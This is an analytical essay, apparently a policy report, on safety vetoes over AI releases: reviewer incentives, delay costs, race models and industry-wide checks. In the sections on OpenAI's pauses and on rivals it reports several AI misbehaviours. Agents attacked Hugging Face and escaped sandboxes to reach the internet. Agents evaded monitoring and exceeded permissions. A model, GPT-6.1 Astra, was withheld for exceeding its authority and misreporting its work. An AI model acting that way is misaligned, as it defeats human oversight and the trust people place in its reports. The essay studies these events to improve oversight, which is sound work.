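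The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a safety organisation that promotes independent double checks, drew a different conclusion from the same weak evidence. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* agreed that good studies are scarce, but argued that hospitals should use the checks selectively rather than abandon them. That seems fair, since most of the evidence is about primed or incomplete checks and reveals little about what two independent nurses could achieve. An AI company can still learn from this evidence what to expect from a second reviewer who is busy and has already seen the first reviewer's conclusion.

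Nurses differ from safety reviewers in ways that could change the result in either direction. Nurses check many doses in a shift, nearly all correct, so their attention drifts. A safety committee sees a few major releases a year and can spend weeks on each. But the committee has no list of correct answers to check an AI model against, as a nurse does when comparing a label with the prescription.

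### The claim that a veto concentrates responsibility

Supporters of vetoes can answer that responsibility is most diffuse when nobody has the power to refuse. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make this argument about military uses of AI research in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. Researchers, universities, funders and procurement offices each control part of the process, so each can blame the others when harm follows, which the paper calls "organized irresponsibility". Ethics reviews can make it worse, because people treat discussing a risk as dealing with it. A binding veto gives one body the power and the duty to stop a harmful use, so that body can't claim the decision belonged to someone else.

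This is a plausible account of moving from no veto to one. Sahoo and colleagues support it with a mathematical model, but the model assumes the conclusion. It divides responsibility equally among *n* people in a chain and multiplies by the chance that they coordinate, which gives an enforceable fraction of

α^(*n* − 1)/*n*

where α is the chance that each additional person coordinates. With their default of α = 0.95 and six people, the fraction is about 0.13. Most of the fall comes from dividing by six, since even perfect coordination would give only 0.17. Wherever a veto exists, however, the model sets the fraction to 1, however long the chain is.

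The model treats restraint in the same way. Without a veto, each organisation chooses its own restraint, which is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the default figures. With a veto, the modeller sets the level. If organisations document their ethics reviews fully, harm falls from 100 to about 98 without a veto, and to 20 with a veto and a restraint of 0.8. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two numbers that the model fixes by assumption.

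The formula also cannot show what another veto would do, because the result depends on whether veto holders share responsibility, which is the point in dispute. Once one person has a veto, enforceability is 1, and adding a second veto holder leaves it at 1. If the two veto holders shared responsibility as the model's other actors do, enforceability would fall to 0.475.

Their historical comparisons are better evidence. American research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that can block a study before it starts. The government strengthened these rules after the Tuskegee study was exposed, in which officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Sahoo and colleagues credit the boards with greatly reducing such abuses, while acknowledging that their quality varies and that an institution's interests can capture them. The boards came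 with consent rules and the threat of losing federal money, so it is hard to know how much the veto achieved by itself. They also introduced a first binding veto, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and its Safety and Security Committee can each already refuse a release.

### Arrangements that keep reviewers careful

A company can limit shirking by making one named person responsible for each decision, as the former Space Force Association chairman proposed. If several people hold vetoes, the company can give each a separate question, such as whether the model helps people make biological weapons or whether it stays within its instructions. Then no one can assume that a colleague has covered their question. But nobody may be responsible for a danger outside the assigned questions, so someone must also be responsible for deciding whether the list is complete.

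A second reviewer is less likely to be swayed by the first if she gathers her own evidence. She could test the model herself and write down her findings before reading the first reviewer's report. This takes longer than countersigning a report, so it makes most sense for the releases that could do the most damage, much as the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends independent checks for the riskiest drugs.

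Written reasons help reviewers interpret each other's approvals. An approval without reasons could mean that a reviewer looked for a danger and found none, or that she never looked. If she has to write what she tested and what she left out, a colleague who has seen a warning sign can tell whether her approval is a reason to doubt that sign. Reviewers who record their views separately, then discuss them before voting, get independent findings as well as the discussion that Coughlan recommends.

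Reviewers will give honest reasons only if it is safe for them to do so. Sahoo and colleagues want a veto to come with triggers set in advance, a procedure for appeals and protection against retaliation. Triggers help because a reviewer who refuses under a published rule does not have to defend her judgement against everyone who approved. Appeals reduce the harm from a mistaken refusal, so she has less reason to ignore a warning.

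A company could also measure how careful its reviewers are by slipping models with known faults into the review, as the hospital simulation did with planted mistakes, and counting how many each person catches. It could tell some reviewers that they are the only check and others that a colleague will look afterwards. If the second group caught far fewer, the company would know that its reviewers were relying on each other, and could work out whether two reviewers still caught more than one careful person. Reviewers who expected planted faults might try harder than in ordinary work, so the company would need to mix the faulty models into real reviews without announcing when.

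## What delay costs and what it buys

Reviewers who run their own tests and write out their reasons take longer than reviewers who countersign a report. How long they delay a release depends heavily on how the company schedules them, and delays of the same length can cause large losses or almost none.

### Reviews in sequence and at the same time

Suppose each review takes two weeks and ends in approval 80% of the time. After an objection, the company fixes the model and the whole process starts again. With a single review, approval takes 2.5 weeks on average, because the company needs an average of 1/0.8, or 1.25, attempts.

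If the second reviewer starts only after the first has approved, an objection from the second sends the model back to the first. Two reviews then take 5.6 weeks on average, and three take 9.5. If all the reviewers start on the same day, two reviews take 3.1 weeks on average and three take 3.9. In general, *n* reviews of *w* weeks, each with a chance *p* of approval, take an average of *w*(1/*pⁿ* − 1)/(1 − *p*) weeks in sequence and *w*/*pⁿ* weeks at the same time.

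| Reviews | In sequence, and an objection restarts them all | In sequence, and only the objector looks again | At the same time, and an objection restarts them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 2 | 5.6 weeks | 5.0 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 3 | 9.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| 4 | 14.4 weeks | 10.0 weeks | 4.9 weeks |

Going from one review to three in sequence adds 7 weeks, of which 1.4 come from having more reviewers and 5.6 from making them wait for each other.

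Asking only the objector to look again, instead of all three reviewers, saves 2 weeks, but it is risky for AI models. If the company retrains the model to satisfy one reviewer, the others have approved only the earlier version. A change that makes the model refuse more hacking requests might also make it report less accurately on its own work.

Review times vary widely around the averages. Three reviews in sequence take 6 weeks even if everyone approves at the first attempt, and about 18% of models take more than 12 weeks. When the reviews run in parallel, about 1% of models take more than 12 weeks, so the company can plan a launch date with more confidence.

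Simultaneous review takes more work than sequential review, in which an early objection spares later reviewers from starting. Three reviewers carry out an average of 5.9 reviews per approved model when they work simultaneously, compared with 4.8 in sequence. A company should therefore still start with a quick test that takes little work if it catches many faults. A second advantage of running the long reviews simultaneously is that no reviewer can relax because a colleague has already approved the model.

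### What a week is worth

A review delays a launch only if it is still unfinished when everything else is ready. If engineers and sales staff need four weeks to prepare anyway, three simultaneous reviews delay the launch by 0.9 weeks on average, and three in sequence delay it by 5.5 weeks.

The invented release earned its company $1 billion and gave customers another $6 billion in value. If those gains come evenly over the year before a successor replaces the model on a fixed date, each week of delay costs about $135 million. If the successor is delayed too, the loss from this model is smaller, but customers also get every later model late.

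A mistaken objection therefore costs about $540 million if it holds the model for four weeks, a thirteenth of the $7 billion it costs if it blocks the model for good. In the invented company with 100 proposed releases, each further reviewer was worth adding only if the ratio of the cost of a harmful release to the cost of a false stop was 4.75 times higher than the previous reviewer required. Cutting the cost of a false stop to a thirteenth multiplies that ratio by 13, which justifies one or two more reviewers. The calculation leaves out customers who move to a rival during the four weeks and do not come back.

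### Faster drug approval

Economists have estimated the cost of delay in American drug approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which uses the money to hire reviewers and aims to decide on applications by set deadlines. Approvals became faster, although the agency kept its veto.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the law was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together, or the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the first two versions of the law, and later withdrawn for safety reasons, led to the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years.

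They called the second figure an extreme upper bound, since a slower review would probably have approved some of those drugs too. But it leaves out drugs that did harm and stayed on the market. The first figure is the estimated value of the extra sales, company profits included, divided by $100,000 per life-year, rather than a count based on patients who lived longer. At $300,000 per life-year, the same gains would equal about 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, which could be more or less than the second figure.

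Hiring more reviewers lets an agency do the same work sooner, while a deadline may lead it to approve a drug it would otherwise have studied for longer. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though agency officials disputed the data.

The life-year comparison applies only loosely to AI. A regulator can withdraw a drug, but a company cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. The harms could also be much larger. A pandemic that killed 25 million people, each with 40 years left to live, would take a billion life-years. If faster AI releases raised the chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be a million life-years, more than three times the highest estimate of what faster drug approval gained.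 Philipson and colleagues could work from drugs that had been withdrawn, but nobody has a comparable record for disasters of this kind.

The benefits of an AI model are also easier to replace than those of a drug. A patient with no other treatment may die before a drug is approved, but someone waiting for a new model can use the old one and will probably have a better one within months. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, users lost only its improvements over GPT-6 Astra for seven weeks. Delay could do much more harm if a model speeds up medical research or helps defenders fix security flaws before attackers find them.

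### Waiting to learn

A company that waits may learn something that changes its decision. The invented release has an expected value of $2 billion today, which is the $7 billion gain minus the $5 billion expected loss from a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster.

If the company waits four weeks and learns nothing, the release is worth only about $1.5 billion. If four weeks of testing would certainly reveal whether the model is dangerous, the company can then release it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth $6.4 billion. Waiting is worth more than releasing immediately if the tests would catch more than about 11% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms.

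Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study this choice for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may cause great damage, and industries that have adopted it cannot always switch back to the old one. Society learns about the risk over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

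In their model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because more is at stake if it proves harmful. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt it too fast, and a rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally does not fully correct the problem. This is a reason to prefer a reviewer who can approve some uses of a model and postpone others over one who can only accept or refuse the whole release.

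### When use teaches more than waiting

Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) examines how the best pace of adoption depends on the way society learns about harms. If harms come to light mainly when people use AI, a company that waits learns little, and faster adoption reveals them sooner. His case for speed is stronger if people can reverse adoption once they discover a harm.

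Suppose four more weeks of laboratory tests would reveal only 5% of dangerous models, while a four-week release to 1% of customers would reveal half of them. The laboratory tests would avert $0.25 billion of expected harm, less than the $0.54 billion cost of the delay, while the limited release would avert about $2.5 billion. If the danger grows in proportion to use, the limited release would add only about $4 million of expected harm.

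But some dangers do not grow in proportion to use. One customer might be enough to build a weapon, and one copy of the model might be enough to break out of its controls. A trial would then reveal the danger by causing the harm. Limited release therefore works much better for faults that show up as many small incidents, such as a model's habit of misreporting its own work, than for a single irreversible incident. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly and Gans's advice to speed up can both be right for different kinds of harm.

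A company can sometimes turn an accident into a test. OpenAI first learned of one fault when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It then took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added forbidden targets as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests. Astra, a later model, never did, though it can often tell when it is being tested.

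### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 show what a company can do with the time. The disruption from the first began in July, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), although people often date it to August because OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. On 20 July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with many more restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

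OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It doesn't give exact dates, but the pause probably fell between 20 July and 6 August, when most of the Astra-class training served to test the new protections. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run longer, restarting it on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments.

The reason for the pause is also not entirely clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which led to further restrictions. But in its September account, OpenAI linked the pause itself to the Hugging Face attack.

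OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what the company changed after the attack. Before it, OpenAI monitored the training runs it considered riskiest. It extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model could use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also isolated model-written code more strictly, cut risky work off from the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit.

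OpenAI's new alarm alerts the safety, security and research teams when the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if no one has proved that the breach is real.

OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring inference (the running of models) takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference itself. Over a year, that equals the computing power used in about ten weeks of the monitored work, so the permanent safeguard may well be a greater burden on OpenAI than the two-week pause was.

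The restrictions on Astra from 7 August seem to have disrupted work less than they might have, because researchers found other uses for the computers. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but growth in other models' use offset about 85% of that drop. The figures in OpenAI's account imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the capacity in the workloads it analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. This makes a restriction on one model easier for a company to accept. It also suggests that such a veto may do little to slow AI development as a whole, since the computers kept working on other models.

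### The September halt

Despite the first pause, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company said it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. That would mean OpenAI waited 18 days before stopping, but the date is more probably a typo for 20 September.

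OpenAI used the halt to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. They also found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. It patched the flaws and resumed training with internet access blocked.

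The search also helped people outside OpenAI. One of the flaws it found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on systems that used it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. In 11 days, the search found weaknesses that the summer's rebuilding had missed or left in place. OpenAI would have learned much less if it had spent those days only waiting.

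Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that test AI systems for safety, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security limits and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

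The reviewers' full report to OpenAI was 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The review also ended nearly six weeks before the September halt began, so it doesn't cover the repairs OpenAI made during the halt.

METR and Redwood did their review while OpenAI was rebuilding its systems, so the review probably added little delay. But this meant they assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Checking the repairs would take another review, which could start only after OpenAI had finished them.

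## Whether competitors fill the gap

While one company waits, a rival may release a similar model. Displacement is the share of the harm one company avoids by waiting that rivals cause anyway. It is close to zero when nobody else can build a comparable model and close to 100% when several companies already have one.

In the invented company, the second reviewer's veto was worth adding if a harmful release was more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false stop. If half the harm she averts happens anyway because competitors cause it, that break-even ratio doubles to about 11.3. If 90% does, the ratio rises to about 56. In general, if a fraction *d* of the harm happens anyway, the ratio is 1/(1 − *d*) times as high.

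Someone who considers a harmful release 500 times as bad as a false stop should want four independent reviewers if there are no rivals, but three at 90% displacement. Someone who considers it 10 times as bad should want two reviewers if there are no rivals, and none at 90% displacement.

Whether competitors fill the gap depends on how many there are and how careful they are. Suppose three rivals each build a model with the same danger, and each has one reviewer who independently stops 80% of harmful releases. The chance that at least one of the models is released is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With ten such rivals it is about 89%, and if any rival has no reviewer, it is 100%.

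Rivals replace benefits as well as harms. The ratio of 56 includes the full loss from every false stop, which is the right measure for the company's shareholders, who lose the revenue even if a rival earns it. But if customers can get 90% of the same value from a rival's safe model, the public loses only about a tenth as much when this one is blocked. When rivals replace harms and benefits in equal proportion, the public's break-even ratio is 5.6 again. Displacement therefore gives a company a stronger reason to resist a veto than it gives the public.

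### A race between teams

Rivals may also change their behaviour in response to a veto. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

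A team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5, meaning it takes half the possible precautions, scores 0.2. It beats a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, which scores 0.1.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

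Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams trims its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, teams choose complete safety. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

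Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, which means that dropping every precaution gives a team the same advantage as the largest possible gap in capability.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
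|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes disaster less likely. Adding teams usually makes it more likely, but can make it less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

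In every column of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because information lets them judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

The model does not include a veto, but one can be added. Suppose there are two teams and a veto holder makes one of them take complete precautions. The other team knows this, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The unrestrained team raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it is now likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The restrained team wins one race in three instead of one in two, but its wins never end in disaster, so its expected value rises from 0.25 to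 0.33.

With five teams, the four unrestrained ones still compete with each other, so they raise their safety only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%. The restrained team accounted for 16 of the 80 percentage points before the veto and now almost never wins. Because the total falls by only 5 points, the other teams add back about 11 of those 16, or 69%. With two teams, displacement is negative, because the rival also becomes more cautious, which reduces the risk further.

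Armstrong and colleagues note that their model omits several things, including differing levels of enmity between teams, uncertain information and a race that unfolds over time. Their race also ends with the first winner, whereas AI companies release one model after another. Each release shows rivals what is possible, and they can study the product or train their own models on its answers. A leader that withholds a model may therefore slow its followers, which would make displacement lower than the race model implies.

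### How quickly rivals catch up

The closest thing to a test came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, to approved organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the model better than earlier frontier models at carrying out multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable and that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was available to anyone.

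The institute's suite has 95 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, passed 52.4%. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

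The two events were 23 days apart, too short a time for OpenAI to have built GPT-5.5 in response, so it would have built the model whatever Anthropic did. According to the institute, skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so a rival can develop the same dangerous skill without aiming for it. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) also pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user.

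This is strong evidence that rivals can match a capability quickly, but weaker evidence about harm. The institute measured the models' capabilities, but what a criminal could do with GPT-5.5 also depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards blocked malicious requests. Anthropic's restriction may still have been useful if the approved organisations spent those weeks fixing flaws in their own systems.

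Other rivals take longer to catch up. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability, up from its earlier estimate of three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

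*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers may use outside hosting services that run open models badly.

Suppose a harmful model would do its damage evenly over a year, until a successor replaced it. If a veto blocks that model and a rival releases an equally capable and harmful one later in the year, the rival's model does only the damage from the remaining months. The ratios below again count the full loss from each false stop.

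| A rival matches the model after | Displacement | Break-even ratio for the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 94% | about 90 |
| 4 months | 67% | 17 |
| 6.5 months | 46% | 10 |
| 12 months or more | 0% | 5.6 |

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. That August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI released its own full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave people about six months to get used to the idea of machine-written text, but the danger turned out to be small at the time, so there was little harm to prevent or displace.

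Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set one off that November by releasing ChatGPT. When Anthropic released Claude the following March, OpenAI already led the market. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the race by a few months at most, although nobody can know how the companies would have behaved if Anthropic had released first.

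### Harms that a rival does not replace

Displacement is complete only if a rival's model is as capable and as harmful as the withheld one, and is released no later than the withheld one would have been. Mythos and GPT-5.5 came close to meeting the conditions on capability and timing. The condition on harm is the easiest to overlook, because equally capable models can have very different faults.

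OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authority and misreported its work. An equally capable model from a rival would not necessarily have those faults. Customers who switched to one without them would have got most of the same benefits, so the veto would have prevented real harm while depriving them of little. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it could do, and any model that can do the same things brings the same danger. Rivals are therefore likely to bring back much of the harm a veto prevents when the reviewer objects to a capability, but little of it when she objects to a defect.

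Some risks also add up across companies. If two companies each have a 1% chance that a model breaks out of its controls during training, the chance of at least one breakout is about 2%. If one company stops its run, the chance falls to 1%, unless the other responds by training faster or less carefully. By contrast, an attacker who wants help with a virus needs only one model that will provide it, so a second such model adds little risk.

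OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He noted that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The argument that someone else will build the same system is a poor reason for a company to skip its own precautions against such dangers.

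A company's position in the race matters most for dangerous capabilities. If the leader withholds a model, the world gains the time its followers need to catch up. Withholding a follower's model achieves almost nothing if a rival's public model can already do the same things. Anthropic briefly led in cyberattack skills in April, but by May, opening Mythos to everyone would have added much less danger than on the day of the announcement.

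A company that trails in general capability can still lead in a more dangerous form of release. If the best open-weight developer publishes a model that matches last winter's closed ones, the model offers no new capabilities, but users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. A safety veto at that company could prevent harm that OpenAI and Anthropic's existing products do not cause.

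If a safety veto blocks a model's release, the company loses revenue but can still use the model to build the next one. It keeps its technical position, so rivals gain less than they appear to, but the dangers of using the model inside the company remain. A veto on training removes those dangers but also weakens the company's technical position.

The line between the two kinds of veto is not sharp. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continues during Anthropic's six-week delay to the first stage of training its next model. The company is also trying out a limit that falls between the two. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that raises the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but it may use it for security and safety work if internal checks find it safe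 enough.

### How companies use the argument

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules both take rivals' behaviour into account. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

This rule is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, since a leader's pause gains time and a follower's gains little. It works poorly for accidents in training, where a pause prevents harm whatever the company's position. It also makes the pledge weakest when the race is closest, which is when the race model predicts teams will take the most risk.

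OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework included a clause allowing the company to relax its requirements after a competitor's risky release. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The clause may not survive in this form as OpenAI rewrites the framework.

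Those conditions in effect depend, rightly, on whether displacement is high. But the company itself makes that judgment, and a rival's sales give it an incentive to conclude that displacement is high. If several companies have such a clause, one company's lapse also lets all the others relax their precautions, and the next comparison starts from the lower standard. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until none gains by cutting further.

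In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects rivals to copy restraint as well as recklessness, and calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this worked for safety vetoes, one company's veto would spread to others, and competitors would fill less of the gap over time.

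His evidence is his own account of hiring, and recruits have a reason to please their new employer. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Responding to this admission, the blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety. He does not think running both races is worthwhile if the best safety practices are still inadequate.

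The postponed training run is better evidence that a company will accept some disadvantage. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much of that improvement as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

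Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Amodei's essay contained other news that day, including how much software the company now writes for itself, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. It does count against the assumption that investors always punish companies for holding back.

### A check that binds every company

A veto that covers every company able to build a model prevents one of them from releasing it after another is blocked. Suppose four companies can each build the same harmful model, and each has one reviewer who independently stops 80% of harmful releases. The chance that at least one company releases the model is 59%. If one company adds a second reviewer, the chance falls to 51%. If instead all four must also get approval from one shared reviewer, who is just as accurate and makes a single decision about the model, it falls to 12%.

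The shared reviewer's mistakes also apply to all four companies, so if she wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, nobody gets them. Under separate vetoes, customers almost never lose a safe model altogether, because at least one company will nearly always release its version. For each harmful model the shared reviewer keeps off the market, the public loses about two safe ones. That trade is worthwhile if releasing a harmful model is much worse than wrongly blocking a safe one, but people who think harmful releases are rare will consider it a bad one.

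Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits of this kind in November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay published eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

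OpenAI cites the risk that competitors will fill the gap as a reason for shared thresholds. Its September halt hurt its competitive position, and it had to make that decision without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Shared thresholds would let a company be careful without falling behind.

The proposal needs a measure of capability that all the companies accept. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki himself acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit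 while its model became much more capable. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

Publishing such figures could also make the race worse. In the race model, which assumes that teams cannot make agreements, the chance of disaster with two teams at full enmity is 50% when nobody knows any team's capability and 67% when everyone does. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes trust and agreement harder. A shared limit also does little good if members cannot tell who has passed it. Measuring progress therefore makes most sense when someone can also enforce the limit.

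Amodei wants a government to slow AI development by law. He calls stopping it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Under his proposal, authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set thresholds above which a company must show matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He has not proposed values for these thresholds. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying now.

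An agency with these powers would be a veto player over every frontier company in its jurisdiction. Its strength would depend on whether companies must wait for its approval or may proceed unless it objects. Critics of Amodei's September essay had questioned whether tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Amodei would limit the law to frontier companies, which partly addresses the concern about competition but not the one about influence, because those companies are best placed to shape the thresholds.

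Companies could try to agree among themselves to hold back products, but competition law generally restricts such deals between rivals. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. That month, OpenAI also called for compatible national and international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

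The closest thing so far to an industry-wide arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures help anyone who wants to know what rivals are doing, which was the subject of OpenAI's complaint about its own halt. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and an auditor who reports a problem cannot stop a release. It therefore adds no veto player unless a company gives its auditor or committee that power, and a company that does so takes on the competitive disadvantage alone.

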